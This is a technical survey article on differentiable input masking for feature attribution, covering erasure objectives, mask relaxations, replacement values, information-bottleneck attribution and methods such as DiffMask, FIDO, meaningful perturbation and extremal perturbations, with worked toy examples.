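# Differentiable input masking for feature attribution in neural networks

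## Attribution by erasing inputs

Differentiable input masking is a family of methods for explaining individual predictions of a neural network. Given a trained network and one input, these methods use gradient descent, the procedure that also trains the network, to learn which parts of the input can be erased without changing the output. Researchers developed the main techniques between about 2016 and 2020, on text and image classifiers much smaller than current models.

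The methods belong to feature attribution, the branch of explainable AI that measures how much each feature of an input (a word, a pixel) influences a model's output. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) sort feature attribution techniques into those that perturb the input and record how the output changes, those that take gradients, and those that fit a simple linear model near the input. They class mask learning as a perturbation method, along with older methods that grey out patches of an image.

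A short sentence is enough to fix the notation. Let f be a trained sentiment classifier and x the sentence "a warm and funny film". The input has five features, x₁ to x₅, one per word, and each is in practice a vector of numbers. The output f(x) is the probability of the label "positive". A mask z has one entry per feature: 1 keeps the word and 0 hides it. Most networks cannot take an input with a hole in it, so hiding a word means putting a replacement value b in its place, and the choice of b is a hard question of its own. The network then receives the masked input

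z·x + (1−z)·b

with the multiplication done word by word. For z = (0, 1, 0, 1, 0) that is b, "warm", b, "funny", b.

An attribution score is a number that represents one feature's influence on f(x). Some methods return a set of words instead. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) treats such a set as a coarse attribution, in which each word is either important or not.

Suppose the classifier behaves like this (the numbers are invented):

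| Words kept | Mask z | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| all five | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.97 |
| all but "warm" | (1, 0, 1, 1, 1) | 0.96 |
| all but "funny" | (1, 1, 1, 0, 1) | 0.95 |
| "funny" only | (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) | 0.94 |
| "warm" only | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.93 |
| "a", "and", "film" | (1, 0, 1, 0, 1) | 0.45 |

### Preservation and deletion

Erasure is attribution by looking for a smallest set of inputs, and the objective comes in two forms. The preservation form keeps as few inputs as possible while the output stays put:

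minimise ‖z‖₀ subject to D(f(x), f(z·x + (1−z)·b)) ≤ m

Here ‖z‖₀ is the number of non-zero entries in the mask, D is some measure of the difference between two outputs, and m is the tolerance. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2020) uses this form for DiffMask, which predicts masks from a network's hidden states.

The deletion form hides as few inputs as possible while making the prediction fail. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) formulates it for text classifiers as finding the smallest set of words whose removal changes the label.

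On the invented classifier, with a tolerance of 0.05 in probability, the preservation form keeps one word, which could be either "funny" or "warm". The deletion form has to hide both, since either one alone keeps the label at "positive". A classifier that correctly labels a phrase like "not bad" needs both words to reach "positive", so preservation keeps two words and deletion hides only one. Readers therefore need to know which form produced a highlighted set of words, because the words sufficient for a prediction are the same as those necessary for it only in easy cases.

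Practical methods also differ in what they hold fixed. Covert and colleagues list versions that fix a minimum output, versions that fix the number of kept features, and versions that charge a price for each feature. The priced version of the preservation form is

minimise D(f(x), f(z·x + (1−z)·b)) + λ‖z‖₀

and its second term is the L0 penalty, with weight λ. At λ = 0.02, hiding one more word pays off whenever it raises D by less than 0.02. Most of what follows in the literature is an attempt to minimise this expression, or its constrained cousin, without trying every mask.

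### Too many masks to try

Each word is either kept or hidden, so a sentence of n words has 2ⁿ masks, or about 33.6 million for 25 words. At a thousand forward passes a second, checking them all would take a little over nine hours, and a 40-word sentence would take about 35 years. De Cao and colleagues compared their method with exact erasure solutions only on sentences of at most 25 words, which made up 54% of their sentiment data. The hotel reviews Li and colleagues studied averaged 120 words.

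Trying small sets first helps when a small set is enough to preserve the prediction. If three words out of 25 are enough, the search needs to test at most 2,625 non-empty sets to find them. But a 120-word review has about 3.65 billion sets of exactly six words. The search also cannot safely skip sets by assuming that a larger set always does at least as well as a smaller one, because adding a word to a set that preserves the prediction can change the prediction. Li and colleagues found words whose removal improved the classifier's prediction, such as "bonehead" in a review praising "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer".

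The usual fallback is a greedy search. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word and remeasured the importance of the rest, until the prediction changed. Measuring importance by hiding each remaining word in turn would take at most 325 passes for a 25-word sentence, and they reduced the computation further by estimating importance from gradients. They also ran a beam search, which follows several partial reductions at once.

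Their results raise as much concern about the objective as about the search. On three tasks (reading comprehension, textual entailment and questions about images), the networks often kept their original predictions with only one or two words left. When the reading-comprehension question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", the network still answered correctly, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. But human F1 on reading comprehension, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell from about 81 on full questions to 32 on reduced ones.

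Feng and colleagues explain this as overconfidence on inputs unlike anything in training. When they fine-tuned the networks to be uncertain on reduced inputs, the average reduced question in reading comprehension grew from 2.3 words to 5.0, with no loss of accuracy on normal questions. The exact lengths mean little now because these were 2018 networks. But the objective still makes the smallest preserving set depend on how f behaves on fragments, which f may handle badly.

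### Hiding one input at a time

A much cheaper idea is to hide each word by itself and record the drop:

aᵢ = f(x) − f(x with feature i hidden)

This takes n forward passes on top of the original one. It works well enough when the prediction depends on a single word. Li and colleagues scored words this way on a film-review dataset, averaging over the sentences that contained each word. The highest-scoring words for their best network included "masterpiece", "sweetest" and "dreadful".

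Erasing features one at a time can miss their importance when two features can substitute for each other. For example, an OR model of two features outputs 1 if at least one is present and 0 otherwise. When both are present, hiding the first leaves the output at 1 because the second remains, so a₁ = 1 − 1 = 0. By symmetry, a₂ = 0 as well, even though hiding both features changes the output from 1 to 0.

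Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, illustrated this with the expression "1 OR 1". Hiding either value leaves the answer unchanged, so the one-at-a-time rule wrongly assigns no importance to either. The same happens in the invented film review, where "warm" scores 0.01 and "funny" 0.02, but hiding both lowers the model's output by 0.52.

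Gradients can fail in the same way as erasing one input at a time. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) illustrated this problem, which they called saturation, in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, using a small network whose output stops changing once its two inputs add up to more than 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either to 0 doesn't change the output, and the gradient with respect to each input is also zero.

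The opposite error occurs when features affect the output only in combination. If the output is 1 only when both features are present, hiding either one drops it to 0. Each feature then scores 1, and the scores add up to 2, twice the change they are supposed to account for.

In real text, one-at-a-time scores depend heavily on which other words are present. Feng and colleagues recomputed these scores after each step of a reduction, and in one question "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after a single other word was removed. Štrumbelj and Kononenko instead examined changes across all subsets of features, which gives the two values in "1 OR 1" equal, non-zero contributions. The computation this requires again grows exponentially with the number of features, so they had to approximate it by sampling. A method for the erasure objective therefore has to vary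 many mask entries together without listing the combinations.

### No slope to follow

Neural network weights are also found without exhaustive search. Gradient descent computes the slope of a loss with respect to every weight and moves all the weights slightly downhill at once. Much of what this method needs is already in place for masks. The network f is differentiable, and the formula z·x + (1−z)·b makes sense for values of z between 0 and 1, so the slope of the output with respect to each mask entry can be computed. De Cao and colleagues identify two remaining obstacles: the step that produces a binary mask and the count in the L0 penalty.

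Gradient descent cannot learn a mask defined by a step function. Suppose each word has an adjustable number θᵢ, and its mask value zᵢ is 1 when θᵢ is above zero and 0 otherwise. If θᵢ is 0.30, lowering it to 0.29 leaves zᵢ at 1, so the masked input, the output and the loss don't change. The slope of zᵢ is zero everywhere except at θᵢ = 0, where zᵢ jumps and has no slope. Gradient descent changes θᵢ in proportion to the slope, so θᵢ stays at 0.30 however bad the mask is.

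The count ‖z‖₀ has a similar problem, which would remain even without the step. An entry of 0.9 and an entry of 0.001 each add 1 to the count. Shrinking an entry doesn't lower the penalty unless the entry reaches exactly 0, so the penalty provides no gradient to move entries towards 0.

One solution is a continuous mask, whose entries can take any value from 0 to 1. This removes the step, and a smoother penalty, often the sum of the entries, replaces the count. Lowering an entry from 0.9 to 0.8 now reduces the penalty, and gradient descent can adjust the whole mask at once. Covert and colleagues found relaxations of this kind in several of the methods they surveyed. However, intermediate entries hide a word only partly. An entry of 0.3 passes on a mixture of 30% of the word's vector and 70% of the replacement value, and a network may be able to recover the word from that. De Cao and colleagues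 therefore count any non-zero entry as a leak of information. A low entry is thus weaker evidence than it appears to be that the network can do without the word.

Each entry in a sampled mask is a random draw, and training adjusts the distribution behind the draws. A single draw can still be exactly 0, which hides the word completely, but the average over draws changes smoothly as the distribution changes. If "funny" has a keep-probability of 0.50, raising it to 0.51 raises the expected number of kept words by 0.01, so the expected loss has a usable slope even though the loss for any one mask does not.

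The gradient of the other term, the effect on the output, is harder to estimate. Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to do this for the deletion form. A small network sampled a decision to keep or remove each word. The reward was 0 if the label stayed the same and 1 divided by the number of removed words if it changed. Training then made decisions with higher rewards more likely. Such gradient estimates are noisy, and later methods, including DiffMask, mostly sample from the Concrete or Hard Concrete distributions, which let gradients pass through the sampling step.

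### Explaining a finished model, or training a new one

Li and colleagues kept their sentiment classifier fixed while they trained the word-removing network, and DiffMask also leaves the analysed model unchanged. The resulting mask is therefore a claim about that model, and anyone can check it by running the model on the masked input.

Other researchers train the mask together with the model that uses it. One network, the selector, chooses which words to keep, and a second, the predictor, makes its prediction from those words alone. De Cao and colleagues say that DiffMask swaps the goal and the constraint of this approach. Jointly trained systems minimise task error subject to a limit on how many words are kept, whereas DiffMask minimises the number of words kept subject to a limit on how much the existing model's output may change. Because the predictor adapts to the selector during joint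 training, the kept words show what that pair learned to use and are not evidence about a separate classifier trained on full sentences.

A mask for a finished model can come from a fresh optimisation on each input, or from a single network trained once to output masks for any input, which is called amortisation. Zhang and colleagues note that amortisation needs training up front and then produces each mask in one forward pass. An amortised explainer and a selector both use a second network, so they can look the same on a diagram even though they serve different purposes. The difference is whether the weights of f changed while the masks were being learned.

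## When a masked input counts as removed

Running a finished model on a masked input is a fair check of the mask only if the model really has no access to the features that the mask hides. Covert and colleagues turn this into an exact condition: the output may depend on the values of the kept features and on nothing else in the input. In the notation used here, a mask z removes feature i if

f(z·x + (1−z)·b) = f(z·x′ + (1−z)·b′)

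for all pairs of inputs x and x′ that differ only in feature i, where b and b′ are the replacement values the method would use for each. In the film review, someone could swap a hidden "funny" for "dreadful", or for any other word, and the output would not move.

The condition holds the mask fixed. If a method uses a word to determine whether to mask it, the mask itself can reveal the word, which is a separate problem. A feature that f ignores also meets the condition at any mask value. Since nobody knows in advance which features f ignores, a method needs a mask value that removes a feature regardless of how f uses it.

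### Why a small entry is not enough

Suppose a model's first layer rescales every token vector to unit length, and the replacement value is the zero vector. If "funny" has the vector (3, 4), its length is 5, and the first layer turns it into (0.6, 0.8). A mask entry of 0.01 shrinks the vector to (0.03, 0.04), which has length 0.05, so the first layer still outputs (0.6, 0.8) and the mask has removed nothing. A mask entry of 0 gives (0, 0), which stays (0, 0) after rescaling because real implementations add a tiny constant to the length to avoid dividing by zero. Any word multiplied by 0 therefore looks the same to the rest of the network, which means all the information in its vector has been removed.

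The example is relevant to transformer language models because their normalisation layers also divide out most of a vector's scale. Dividing out the scale causes a problem for a continuous mask with a penalty on the sum of its entries. Lowering all five entries for the film review to 0.01 cuts the sum from 5 to 0.05 without changing the rescaling model's output. Anyone who read the entries as scores would conclude that the output does not depend on any of the words.

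A non-zero replacement value blocks this particular trick, since the rescaled vector then points mostly towards b. But the word is still recoverable. If v is the masked vector and zᵢ the mask entry, then

xᵢ = (v − (1−zᵢ)·b) / zᵢ

for any zᵢ above 0. At an entry of 0.01, the 50,000 words of a vocabulary become 50,000 distinct points close to b, a copy of the embedding table at a hundredth of its size. Later layers may or may not magnify the differences between those points. With a fixed replacement value, only an entry of exactly 0 rules it out for every network, which is why De Cao and colleagues treat any non-zero entry as a leak.

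### Mixing with noise instead

Random noise changes the arithmetic, because no later layer can subtract a draw it has no record of. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, built an attribution method for image classifiers on this idea, called information-bottleneck attribution. They mask activations at an intermediate layer, where each activation still belongs to a particular region of the image. The next layer receives

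z·r + (1−z)·ε

where r is the original activation and ε is a fresh Gaussian draw with the mean and variance that this activation has across the data. At z = 0 the next layer gets pure noise, and the distribution of outputs no longer depends on r. Between 0 and 1 removal becomes a matter of degree, and mutual information measures the degree in bits. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with even odds.

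A simple case has an exact formula. If r is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise is too, the mixture contains signal with variance z² and noise with variance (1−z)². The standard result for a Gaussian channel then gives the information that gets through:

½·log₂(1 + z²/(1−z)²) bits

| Mask entry z | Bits that get through | Average score under the method's own formula |
|---|---|---|
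| 0.9 | 3.18 | 3.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.022 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

A mask entry of 0.1 lets through about a hundredth of a bit of information when the replacement is noise, whereas with a fixed replacement value it would let the whole value through. Rescaling to unit length doesn't recover the signal, because it enlarges the noise by the same factor.

The last column is larger because Schulz and colleagues approximate the true information. They can't compute it for a real network, since that would require the distribution of the masked activation over all possible images. Instead, they use a Gaussian with the activation's original mean and variance, and they treat activations as independent of each other. Their score equals the true information plus a non-negative term that measures how badly this substitute fits. At z = 0.5, the masked feature has variance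 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 while the substitute has variance 1, and the mismatch adds 0.14 bits to the true 0.50. Because the score never understates the true information, a score of zero means that nothing got through.

On a single image, the score also depends on the activation's value. At z = 0.1, an activation exactly at its mean scores 0.015 bits, while one three standard deviations away scores 0.080. The heatmap sums the scores over all channels at a position, so small amounts can add up. At z = 0.1, 512 independent channels would together pass about 4.5 bits, enough to identify one of 23 equally likely alternatives, yet a map of the mask entries would show that position as almost empty.

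Schulz and colleagues fit the mask by minimising the classification loss plus a weight times the total bits. Every mask entry starts at 0.993, so the network at first receives nearly everything. They then run ten steps of gradient descent, each using ten copies of the image with different noise. The entries come from a sigmoid function, which approaches 0 but never reaches it, so in practice the method finds regions with close to zero bits. Schulz and colleagues tested the maps on 11,849 ImageNet photographs in which the labelled object filled less than a third of the frame. For each photograph, they selected as many top-scoring pixels as the object's bounding box contained and measured the share that fell inside the box. For the ResNet-50 classifier the share was 62%, against 47% for the best of the other methods they tried. This is good evidence that the maps highlight where a person would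 look, but weaker evidence about what the classifier uses, since it might well use the background.

The guarantee also has a limit. Schulz and colleagues note that a region with zero bits is unnecessary for the prediction, but the network may still use it when there is no noise. In the invented film review, either "funny" or "warm" could end up with zero bits. They expect the same in photographs with several copies of the object, where the method may discard some of the evidence for the class.

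### What each replacement value assumes

When a mask entry is exactly 0, the model receives only the replacement value for that input, so the result depends on how the model responds to that value.

| Replacement value | What it assumes | Meets the definition of removal? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero means "nothing here" to the model | Yes |
| Blurred copy of the input | Only fine detail matters | No |
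| Learned vector | One vector can serve as a blank for every input | Yes |
| Draw from the feature's own distribution | Features can vary independently of each other | Yes |
| Draw conditioned on the kept features | The generator has learned which values go together | Yes |

Zero is the easiest replacement value to use, but using it relies on the strong assumption that the network treats zero as neutral. A zero pixel is usually black or grey, which are colours that real objects have. In a text model, the zero vector lies among the word vectors, with no guarantee that it is neutral. De Cao and colleagues objected to zero for this reason, and their method, DiffMask, learns its replacement vector along with the masks.

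A blurred image fails the definition because the blur is computed from the pixels it is meant to hide. Covert and colleagues point out that large, smooth objects such as mountains remain visible after blurring. They find a less obvious failure in the tabular version of LIME, a method that explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to perturbed copies of the input. To remove a categorical feature, this version draws a new value from all the values other than the original. A yes-or-no feature has only one other value, so removing a "yes" always produces a "no", and the input keeps all the information it had before.

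The choice between the last two rows of the table is harder, because both satisfy the definition and they can give opposite explanations. Suppose two binary features always agree in the data, each equals 1 in half of the examples, and the model outputs the first one. The input is (1, 1). If we replace the first feature with a random draw from its marginal distribution, the average output falls from 1 to 0.5, which correctly shows that the model uses this feature. But half of the draws produce the input (0, 1), which never occurs in the data.

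Now suppose we draw the replacement for the first feature conditioned on the second, which we keep. The second feature is 1, so the draw is always 1 and the output doesn't change. By this measure the first feature is dispensable and the second is sufficient, although the model doesn't use the second. Conditional sampling measures how much information the kept features carry about the output, and in this data the second feature fully determines it.

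Covert and colleagues favour conditional draws. They argue that averaging the model's output over these draws is the only approach consistent with the axioms of probability, and that it lets all removal-based explanations measure information. They also note that others see benefits in ignoring the dependence between features. The two-feature example suggests that people disagree partly because they are asking different questions. There is reason to prefer the feature's own distribution for learning what the network computes, and conditional draws for learning which inputs are informative. Conditional draws are much harder to produce because they need a good model of the data.

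### Changing only the replacement

Covert and colleagues describe 26 published explanation methods by three choices: how to remove features, which model behaviour to measure, and how to summarise each feature's influence. The replacement value is part of the first choice. Any combination of options is possible. Two older image methods, Occlusion and RISE, both set pixels to zero and measure the prediction, so any disagreement between them about an image comes from how they summarise influence. Occlusion removes one patch at a time, while RISE averages the prediction over random masks that keep a given pixel.

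The choice of which behaviour to measure matters just as much. Suppose a classifier gives a positive review a 0.60 probability of being positive, and hiding the word "bonehead" raises that to 0.80. Measuring the prediction shows that the word lowers the probability by 0.20, and measuring error against the true label shows that it increases the error. But the preservation form of erasure measures any departure from the original output, so the mask has to avoid the 0.20 change caused by hiding "bonehead". The word stays in the explanation because it affected the prediction, even though it pushed the prediction in the wrong direction.

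Comparing replacement values fairly therefore means holding the other two choices still. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, did this with a method called FIDO. FIDO learns a keep-probability for every pixel of an image. At each step it samples masks, fills in the hidden pixels, measures the classifier's log-odds for the class, and adjusts the probabilities. The authors ran it with six ways of filling in:

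- the average colour of the training images
- a blurred copy of the image
- random colours
- the average of the visible pixels in a 15-by-15 window
- a variational autoencoder trained to complete images
- a generative adversarial network trained to complete images, which copies texture from the visible surroundings

Of the six fills, only the last three depend on which pixels are visible. The first three produced maps with more scattered patches away from the object. Chang and colleagues suspect that crude fills activate the edge detectors in the classifier's early layers. They measured the scatter on 1,971 ImageNet photographs as the share of pixels with a keep-probability above 0.5 that lay outside the object's bounding box. The adversarial network gave the lowest share.

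The same team then tested the maps on 1,533 photographs that a ResNet classified correctly. They removed pixels in each map's order of importance and recorded how many it took to lower the log-odds by a given proportion. Maps from the two trained generators needed fewer pixels than maps from the heuristic fills. The team used the adversarial network to fill the removed pixels, and they acknowledge that this may favour the maps made with it. However, the window average and the autoencoder, which did not have that advantage, also beat the heuristic fills.

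Chang and colleagues saw more artefacts when they searched for a small region to delete than for a small region to keep, especially with the average-colour fill. They argue that a classifier with 1,000 classes offers many ways to make one class less likely, since any change that favours one of the other 999 can lower its probability. Researchers use the same freedom to construct adversarial examples. Raising the probability of one particular class with a few pixels is harder, so the team searched for regions to keep in the rest of their experiments.

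None of this shows that the smaller maps are more faithful to the classifier. A generator that can redraw a goose's body from its head lets the mask drop the body, even if the classifier relies on the body in the full photograph. This is the two-feature example again, with a generator supplying the missing value. Some of the compactness Chang and colleagues report may come from what the generator has learned about geese. Their experiments support the narrower conclusion that crude fills add marks to the map that reflect the fill more than the photograph.

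### Inputs unlike anything in training

A replacement value can satisfy the definition of removal exactly and still produce a meaningless output. Suppose the film-review classifier receives five zero vectors and outputs a probability of 0.95 for "positive". That is within 0.05 of its original 0.97, so the smallest preserving set of words is the empty one. Training never included a row of zero vectors, so nothing in training determined the 0.95. A second classifier with the same architecture and accuracy, trained from a different random start, might output 0.20 on the same zeros, and its explanation would then have to include some words. The two explanations of the same review would differ because the networks extrapolate differently.

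*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection against perturbation methods in general, and argues that zero vectors and random tokens reveal how a model extrapolates rather than what the removed word contributed. Feng and colleagues' experiments, in which networks stayed confident on one-word questions, show that the problem occurs in practice. One response is to fill in the masked parts with a generator, which brings the input closer to the model's training data. The alternative is to train the model on masked inputs so that they fall within its training distribution.

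Covert and colleagues describe how training with random masks changes the meaning of a model's output. For example, a classifier can be trained to predict the label of a review after random words have been replaced by zeros. If 55% of the training reviews that match "a", "and" and "film" in the visible positions are positive, an output of 0.55 minimises the usual cross-entropy loss. A well-trained network therefore approximates the probability of the label given the kept words, and a zero now means "missing". This works only if the masks are random, because if training hid words according to their content, the pattern of gaps would carry information about the label.

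Another option is to keep the original model unchanged and train a second one, a surrogate, to reproduce the original's outputs when some features are missing. However, training with masks produces a different f from the one somebody might have wanted to explain, and a surrogate's behaviour on masked inputs is evidence about the original only to the extent that the surrogate has learned to reproduce it.

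### A language model with a trained blank

Madsen and colleagues avoid the mismatch by building masking into a model from the start. Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, is a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters. Ordinary language models learn to predict the next word, whereas masked diffusion models learn to restore words that have been replaced by a special mask token. The share of masked words varies from none to all of them, so the mask token appears throughout training and the network has to learn to treat it as missing text. The authors describe the token's embedding as a trained representation of "no information at this position".

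This answers much of the objection. The mask token meets the definition of removal because it is the same vector whatever word it replaces, and the network has been trained to respond to it. The approach also seems to sacrifice little performance. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models that used 2 to 16 times more computing power. Those are the developer's own figures, and they reflect the effects of other interpretability features as well as the mask token.

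But training with a mask token doesn't expose the network to every pattern of masked tokens. To measure a word's influence, one masks that word and leaves the rest of the prompt intact. Steerling's training splits text into blocks and draws a separate masking rate for each, uniformly between 0 and 1. In a block of 32 tokens, for example, every count of masked tokens from 0 to 32 is equally likely, so only one block in 33 has no masks. At that block size, only about one in 150 trillion ten-block prompts would have exactly one masked token. The main training runs covered 1.35 trillion tokens, which is roughly 4 billion prompts of that length. Fine-tuning on intact prompts could change this, and the network already has to handle intact prompts in normal use. It may well generalise to a single masked token, but training alone doesn't guarantee it.

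Madsen and colleagues define a word's influence as the change in the output when the mask token replaces it, but they compute it with integrated gradients. This method averages the gradient at small steps along a straight line from the mask token's embedding to the word's embedding. Steerling was trained only on the two ends of this line, because training replaced whole tokens. It was no more trained on a vector that is 30% word and 70% mask token than any other network would be, although Madsen and colleagues describe the whole line as a path of states on which the model was trained.

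If one word moves along the line while the others stay in place, the unfamiliar middle does no harm. The gradients add up to the difference between the two ends, apart from a small error due to the finite number of steps. The score is then the same as hiding one word at a time, and it misses words that can substitute for each other. In the usual form of integrated gradients all the words move together, and the middle of the path affects the result. Two versions of the OR model illustrate this, with z₁ and z₂ as the mask entries of its two features:

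first version: z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂

second version: z₁ + z₂² − z₁z₂²

Both versions give the right output for every all-or-nothing mask, so training on such masks can't distinguish them. Integrated gradients from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives the two features ½ each in the first version, but ⅔ and ⅓ in the second, because the versions differ only on partly masked inputs.

Using a blank the model was trained on also doesn't solve the problem of correlated features, and may make it worse. A diffusion language model learns to infer hidden words from visible ones. If "Francisco" is masked in a prompt containing "San Francisco", the model may infer it from the rest of the prompt and produce nearly the same output. The score for "Francisco" would then be close to zero, even if the model uses the word directly when it is visible.

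Madsen and colleagues call an attribution faithful only if it predicts the effect of an intervention to within a stated tolerance. This would be simple to test for input words by masking them singly and in groups, rerunning the model, and comparing the change in output with the attribution scores. But the four interpretability metrics they track as the model grows all concern its internal concepts, and none involves this comparison.

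## Continuous masks fitted by gradient descent

Few classifiers are trained to treat a particular blank value as missing input. The simplest way to explain a classifier without one is to fit a continuous mask to its input by gradient descent. Fong and Vedaldi (2017) did this for image classifiers in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, where they fitted a new mask to each photograph.

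### Meaningful perturbation

Fong and Vedaldi turn the two forms of erasure into two losses. If f_c is the classifier's probability for class c, the deletion loss is

λ‖1−z‖₁ + f_c(masked image)

and the preservation loss is

λ‖z‖₁ − f_c(masked image)

The L1 norm ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values, so ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the mask entries. In the deletion form, hiding more of the image raises the first term, and lowering the class probability reduces the second. In the preservation form, keeping more of the image raises the loss, and raising the class probability lowers it.

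Minimising the deletion loss as it stands gives poor explanations. On a photograph of a cup, the fitted mask had structured swirls along the rim, and GoogLeNet, the classifier under study, no longer recognised the cup. On another photograph, the mask did not remove a pole but added sharp marks to the sky. Fong and Vedaldi call such patterns artefacts. They arise because minimising the loss favours a small change to the image that ruins the classification, which is also the aim of an adversarial attack.

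Their method therefore restricts the patterns a mask can form. The mask has only 28 × 28 entries, which the method enlarges to 224 × 224 and smooths. Gradient descent controls 784 numbers instead of 50,176 and cannot place fine marks. A second penalty, called total variation, grows with the differences between neighbouring entries. The method also shifts the mask against the image by a few pixels at random, so a pattern that works only in one exact position gains little. The full loss is

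λ₁‖1−z‖₁ + λ₂·Σ|difference between neighbours|^β + average over shifts of f_c(masked image)

with λ₁ = 0.0001, λ₂ = 0.01 and β = 3. Hidden regions get a blurred copy of the image, because flat colours and noise create artefacts more easily. Blur is a weak form of removal, so here Fong and Vedaldi accept some leakage in return for fewer artefacts. The fit takes 300 steps, starting from the smallest central disc of blur that wipes out 99% of the class score.

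The exponent β affects how sharp the edges of the finished mask are. Suppose the mask falls from 1 to 0 at the edge of an object. With β = 3, a single step of 1 adds 1³ = 1 to the smoothness penalty, while four steps of 0.25 add 4 × 0.25³ = 0.0625, a sixteenth as much. Some of the fractional entries in a finished mask therefore come from the smoothness penalty, regardless of how those pixels affect the classifier's output. With β = 1, the two edges would have the same penalty.

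Smoothing also loses detail. Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019) point out in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* that tiny bleeds can decide the classification of a medical image. Their method fits a separate mask entry for every pixel and colour channel. Instead of smoothing the mask, it blocks artefacts inside the network by letting a neuron respond to the masked image only if it responded to the original at the same place, and no more strongly. In one test, they started from an empty mask on a picture of an agama, a kind of lizard, and optimised it to reveal pixels that would make the classifier answer "limousine". This worked only without the rule on neuron responses.

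The smoothed masks did reveal some of the network's real behaviour. In a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the deletion mask covered the spoon, although a person would expect the jar of sauce to matter more. When Fong and Vedaldi hid each by hand, the spoon had the larger effect. They suspect that ImageNet's pictures of chocolate sauce contain more spoons than jars. In another photograph, a rival method highlighted the back bumper of a truck, but hiding the bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850. Fong and Vedaldi also found that their own method missed very small objects, which they attribute to the two penalties.

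### What a fractional entry means

A finished mask looks like a heatmap, and it is natural to read an entry of 0.8 as more important than one of 0.25. A model with a single feature is enough to show the problem. Let its output be min(1, 4z), which climbs to 1 as z goes from 0 to 0.25 and then stays there. The preservation loss with an L1 penalty is

1 − min(1, 4z) + λz

Below 0.25, raising z by 0.01 adds 0.04 to the output and 0.01λ to the penalty, so it is worthwhile when λ is less than 4. Above 0.25, the output stays constant and only the penalty grows. The optimum is therefore z = 0.25 for any λ between 0 and 4. The feature is responsible for the whole output, since hiding it takes the output from 1 to 0, but the optimal z reflects where the model saturates, not how important the feature is.

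With two features, the mask can even reverse their order. Let the output be

0.9·min(1, 4z₁) + 0.1·min(1, 1.25z₂)

Hiding the first feature lowers the output by 0.9, and hiding the second lowers it by 0.1. At λ = 0.1 the best mask is z₁ = 0.25 and z₂ = 0.8, so a heatmap would show the second feature more than three times as strongly as the first. At λ = 0.2 the penalty on the second feature outweighs the benefit of keeping it, so its entry drops to 0 and the first feature correctly ranks above the second.

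The L1 penalty also pulls mask entries down in models that do not saturate, an effect known as shrinkage. If the output is simply z and the loss is (1−z)² + λz, the optimum is 1 − λ/2, which depends on the penalty weight λ that the researcher chose. At λ = 0.4 the entry is 0.8, although reproducing the model's output requires the full feature.

Many attribution scores are meant to add up to the difference between the prediction and the output on a blank input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists this property, called completeness, among the axioms it uses to compare methods. Fitted masks do not have this property. In the one-feature model, the difference is 1 but the only score is 0.25.

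An L0 penalty would remove the pull towards small values. In the one-feature model, every z from 0.25 up would have the same loss, λ, so an entry of 1 would be as good as 0.25. Keeping the feature would give a lower loss than dropping it for any λ below 1. Gradient descent can't use this penalty directly, but random masks make a trainable version possible.

### Fixing the area

In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) raise another difficulty with the weights. Class score, mask area and smoothness have no common unit, so when different weights give different masks, there is no clear way to tell which is right. They instead fix the share of the image that the mask may keep and search for the mask of that size with the highest class score, which they call an extremal perturbation. They repeat the search at 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%,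 60% and 80% of the image, and pick the smallest area at which the score matches that of the whole image.

A mask of fixed area is easier to interpret than a penalised mask because it can be read as a claim that a particular 20% of the photograph, for example, is enough for the network's prediction. Fixing the area also makes masks for different photographs comparable, which using the same λ does not.

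To hold the area fixed, the method sorts the mask entries from lowest to highest and compares them with a template of zeros followed by ones. For a mask with ten entries and a target of 30%, the template is seven 0s and three 1s, and the penalty is the sum of squared differences. A mask with three entries at 1 and the rest at 0 has a penalty of 0. Ten entries of 0.3 have the same total, but their penalty is 7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7² = 2.1. The penalty therefore pushes entries towards 0 or 1 as well as controlling the area. The penalty still has a weight, which Fong and colleagues make as large as is numerically possible so that its exact value hardly affects the outcome.

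This solves the problem with the two-feature model above. If the mask may keep half of the input, the two permitted all-or-nothing masks are (1, 0), with an output of 0.9, and (0, 1), with an output of 0.1. The method picks the first feature, whereas the L1 penalty favoured the second.

Fong and colleagues also build smoothness into the mask, so there is no smoothness weight to tune. Ordinary smoothing replaces each entry with an average of its surroundings, which pulls an isolated 1 well below 1. They instead take the maximum over the surroundings, after scaling each entry down with distance. This keeps a 1 at 1, and the scaling limits how quickly the mask values fall around it. The optimisation uses a softened maximum because a true maximum passes a gradient to only one entry at a time. The edges of a region are still fractional.

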